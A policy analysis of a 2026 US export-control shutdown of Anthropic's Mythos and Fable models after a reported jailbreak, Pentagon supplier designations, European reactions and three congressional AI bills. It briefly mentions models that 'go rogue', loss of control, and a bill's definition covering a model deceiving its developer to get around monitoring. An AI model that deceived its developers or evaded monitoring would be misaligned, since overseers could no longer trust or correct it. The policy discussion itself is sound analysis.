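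Four House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 18 to ask what rules he was applying, but he does not appear to have answered publicly. In his July testimony, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, helped explain how the department had reached its decision, but he did not say what another developer would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

### Speed and secrecy

Officials who learn that attackers can misuse a model have a good reason to act before they explain. Advance warning gives an attacker a few more days with the tool, and publishing the evidence may teach others to misuse it the same way. Some critics of the June order accept part of this. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, calls the shutdown reckless but is inclined to believe the people who saw the security briefings,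 and grants that an export control can buy time.

Support for an emergency power also extends beyond the administration. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

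However, even when an emergency justifies acting before a hearing, the hearing can follow within days. The 2018 supply chain act, as written, already works roughly this way. Officials can also keep the details of a jailbreak from the public while giving them to the developer, which needs them to fix the model. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence in June. Krikorian says officials also stopped the government's AI testers from publishing during that time, which would have left outsiders even less able to judge the danger.

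How much delay is tolerable depends on what the jailbreak does. If it let thousands of strangers break into hospital networks over a weekend, nobody would want the government to wait 30 days for the developer's reply. Waiting until Monday would do little harm if the jailbreak only found flaws that other models on sale could also find. In the first few hours, officials often won't know which case they are facing, which is a reason to let them stop a model briefly on weak evidence but require much better evidence to keep it offline.

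### The Pentagon's choice of suppliers

A military should not have to rely on a company it distrusts. The national security memorandum of June 5 bars suppliers from disabling or changing AI that troops depend on unless the government approves, and tells agencies to apply this principle through contract clauses or other means.

Critics of the designations mostly accept that principle but object to how the Pentagon applied it. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, said in its *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's decision "should alarm any government contractor." He argued that agencies should not use a designation to punish a company over a disagreement.

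It is reasonable to ask for better evidence the more a decision affects people who had no part in the dispute. If the Pentagon had declined to renew its contract, the decision would have affected mainly the Pentagon and Anthropic. Barring Claude from contractors' work also affects an aircraft maker that was happy with the product, and a public label can scare off a hospital that has nothing to do with the military.

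A fault in a subcontractor's software is just as dangerous to a pilot as a fault in software the Pentagon buys itself. The Pentagon's defenders can point this out, but it supports a rule that covers every supplier. The memorandum's contract clauses could be such a rule. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have to accept the same terms, and officials would have less room to single out a company that had annoyed them. The Pentagon would still need something like Section 3252 for actual saboteurs, because a clause would not stop a supplier that signs it and then cheats.

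### Favoritism and disclosure

R Street objects that the June order singled out one company even though the same technique worked on rivals' models. It argues that a policy based on national security would have applied to the whole industry. Officials answered that Mythos was more capable than its rivals.

Without a published threshold, though, officials acting in good faith cannot easily prove it. A rule covering every model above a certain score on a named hacking test would let outsiders check whether the government had treated companies alike. Developers might tune their models to score just below the threshold, so officials would still need some discretion, but they would have to explain each use of it.

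The order may also have made people less willing to look for flaws. Amazon's researchers found a weakness and told the company that could fix it, which is what security experts normally hope for. If such a report can take a product off the market, developers have less reason to search hard for flaws or write down what they find, and competitors have more reason to report them. CEPA notes that Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, although Amazon also sells Claude and stood to lose business from the shutdown.

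Kessler's testimony suggests that the government expects the opposite, that the threat of an order will make developers come forward. When Anthropic got its models back, it promised to report significant jailbreaks, which is some evidence for this view. But a company can keep that promise and still put less effort into finding jailbreaks.

A legal duty to report would treat developers more equally, if Congress defines it well. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the three proposals, shows how hard that is. In its July version, a "critical safety incident" means unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Amazon's finding was probably none of these, because nobody had stolen the weights or come to harm. A duty to report only such incidents might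 not cover a similar jailbreak in the future.

### The cost to defenders

Krikorian's main evidence that the shutdown hurt security comes from his own company. The Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release using an earlier Mythos model. By late May, Anthropic had used the model to report 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had a fix.

Those figures show that the model was useful, but they are weaker evidence that losing it for 18 days did much harm. As Krikorian says, the shortage is of people to sort through the reports and fix the code. Projects with more than a thousand unfixed flaws could have kept busy without finding new ones, although Fable 5 might also have helped them write the fixes. A year-long ban would have been much more damaging.

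Krikorian also argues that attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere. In a simulated multi-step cyberattack run by the British government's AI testers, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries and the earlier Mythos model in three. Ten tries are too few to rank the two models, and the results don't cover Mythos 5. Still, they suggest that the order could delay attackers but not stop them. CEPA expects Chinese models, which American export controls don't apply to, to match Fable 5 within months.

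A delay of a few months is still worthwhile if defenders use it to fix their software, but the June order also took Mythos 5 away from them. Lutnick partly corrected this on June 26 with a list of organizations that could use the model again. A similar exemption on the first day would have made the order much easier to justify.

### European dependence on American models

Many European politicians took the order as proof that their countries rely too much on American technology. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* collects French reactions from nearly every part of the political spectrum. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch." Jordan Bardella, the leader of the far-right National Rally, urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." European Commission spokesperson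 Thomas Regnier said Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning more control over the technology it depends on, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

The administration's memorandum supports their concern. Just Security points out that the June order forced Anthropic to treat allied governments in a way that the memorandum says no supplier should be able to treat the United States.

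Christakis, who studies AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, replies that Europe was not the target. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When the company didn't, they used export law, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, because it was the strongest power immediately available. He finds no law that would have let the government cut off Americans as quickly. The shutdown then affected a bank in Ohio as much as one in Lyon, which would be strange if the measure had been aimed at Europe.

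This account is probably right that the order was not aimed at the allies. It also described the effects accurately until June 26, when the Commerce Department began to relax the order by letting many American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Foreign ones, including those in allied countries, had to wait longer.

Christakis recognizes that the argument about dependence does not require a hostile motive. The bank in Lyon loses its model overnight whether or not officials in Washington considered France. He also criticizes using nationality as a security filter, because the order denied the models to a French expert protecting a power grid but not to an American criminal. A former US official quoted in the New York Times called it "absurd" to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China while keeping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model.

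It is less clear how Europeans should respond. Some said they were better off without the models. Christakis thinks reducing dependence is a sensible long-term aim but advises against giving up the models now, because European banks and hospitals need them to find security holes before attackers do. R Street predicts that other countries will develop their own AI or look for other partners. But a country that switches to a model hosted in China depends instead on Beijing, whose draft export controls show that it wants the power to restrict Chinese technology. Running a model from downloaded weights gives better protection, because no government can switch off a copy on a hospital's own servers.

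### What Anthropic and other groups want

Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. After the order, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law.

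Anthropic's later lobbying makes its support for a blocking power harder to assess. In October Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Hashim supports strict regulation, and any law with clear limits makes some actions harder for officials who can now improvise. But if the government could almost never meet the test in Anthropic's bill, the company's support for a blocking power would mean little.

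Other groups want more government control. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. R Street would probably find much of this too strict, but it also wants durable and predictable rules, so the two disagree less about whether to write rules in advance than about what those rules should require.

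### Testing the existing powers

Krikorian wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it. CEPA asks who decides, on what evidence and through what process. For each measure against Anthropic, the table covers five questions based on these demands, including how the measure ends.

| Question | June order | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
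|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a published standard? | Only an "unacceptable risk" of reaching foreign military intelligence, with nothing specific to AI models | Yes, the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system | Yes, but the D.C. Circuit reads it to cover openly stated limits on a product |
| What evidence do officials need? | Enough to satisfy BIS | A written finding; the California court wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage | A written finding; the D.C. Circuit relied largely on how Anthropic says it trains Claude |
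| Does the company get notice? | No | Not under the statute, but the California court held that the Constitution required it for Anthropic | Yes, with 30 days to respond, except in an emergency |
| Who reviews the decision? | BIS; courts mainly if officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution | Federal trial courts, though official secrecy may prevent review | The D.C. Circuit alone |
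| When does it end? | When BIS decides | No fixed date | No fixed date, but the agency must review it every year |

The June order does worst on nearly every question, yet it ended soonest. Anthropic could negotiate a specific fix with the Commerce Department, while the Pentagon distrusted the company itself. Section 4713 has the best procedure on paper, but a good procedure gives a company little protection if almost any conduct meets the standard. The procedure did not help Anthropic much, because the Pentagon used the emergency exception and the judges read the definition broadly.

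### The three proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan released a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by two House Democrats and one Republican.

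All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in what a developer must do before release and who does the testing:

| Proposal | Before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards; developers follow their own published safety plans | Independent verification organizations |
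| MONITOR Act | The developer needs the government's approval | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | The model must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

#### Standards and evidence

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone build a cyber weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

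A jailbreak that exposes a few known flaws would fall far below this threshold, but one that helped criminals shut down a large port might meet it. To meet it in June, officials would have had to argue that Amazon's technique could work on much harder targets, which is the main question the public evidence does not settle.

The definition also excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic could have pointed out that many of the flaws in Amazon's report were already public. Showing that GPT-5.5 could find them too might have helped less, because GPT-5.5 is itself an AI model. The bill's wording on cyber weapons covers only assistance that is "not publicly available," so lawyers could argue about whether help from a rival's model counts as public.

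*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision added a category for risks from AI that improves itself. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power less precisely, as one for a "serious and immediate danger." That phrase is easier to apply to a danger nobody has foreseen, but it gives officials much more room to decide what counts as such a danger.

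Each way of testing has a weakness. Government evaluators inside a company could have tried Amazon's technique on harder code within hours, but they would work for the same government that decides whether to stop the model. Independent organizations would be further from political pressure. Under the July FRONTIER text, they must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they can lose their licenses if models they have verified turn out to be unsafe. They can avoid that penalty if they flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. These rules give them a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many.

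#### Notice, review and duration

The July FRONTIER text requires the regulator to take public comments on its rules and to issue the main ones within 180 days. Developers would therefore know much of what the government expected before it acted against them, unlike Anthropic in June.

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. Until then, the secretary might have to decide what is too dangerous without finished standards from the regulator. Delaying the emergency power as well would leave the government without it for 18 months of rapid progress in AI. Congress could instead require each early halt to expire after a short period unless the secretary published reasons for extending it.

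The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promised "due process" when they released their outline, but their announcement did not describe a hearing or an appeal. These details matter because an order can do most of its damage before a judge reviews it. The June order, for example, ended before any judge ruled on Legion LegalTech's lawsuit against it.

How long a measure lasts depends partly on which side delay hurts. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator keeps the model off the market without ordering a halt. The July FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The government would have to act first, which would give the developer a decision to challenge. A suspension would need a deadline or a required review to make it temporary.

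None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. California officials proposed their own emergency shutdown power in November, so a developer could satisfy the Commerce Department and still face a shutdown order from California.

#### The older powers

A new law might change little in an emergency if Congress leaves the existing powers as they are. Krikorian says that in June the administration bypassed its own ten-day-old executive order and used export controls, the fastest and least accountable tool it had. A future commerce secretary could likewise skip a careful new procedure and send a letter that takes effect at once. Congress could prevent this by requiring officials to use the new procedure whenever they are concerned that a model itself is dangerous, and by reserving export controls for cases where someone is sending the weights or other controlled technology abroad.

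The three proposals are also mainly about dangerous models, whereas the Pentagon's complaint was about a supplier. Preventing another such dispute would probably require changing purchasing law, for example by narrowing the definition of supply chain risk in Section 4713.
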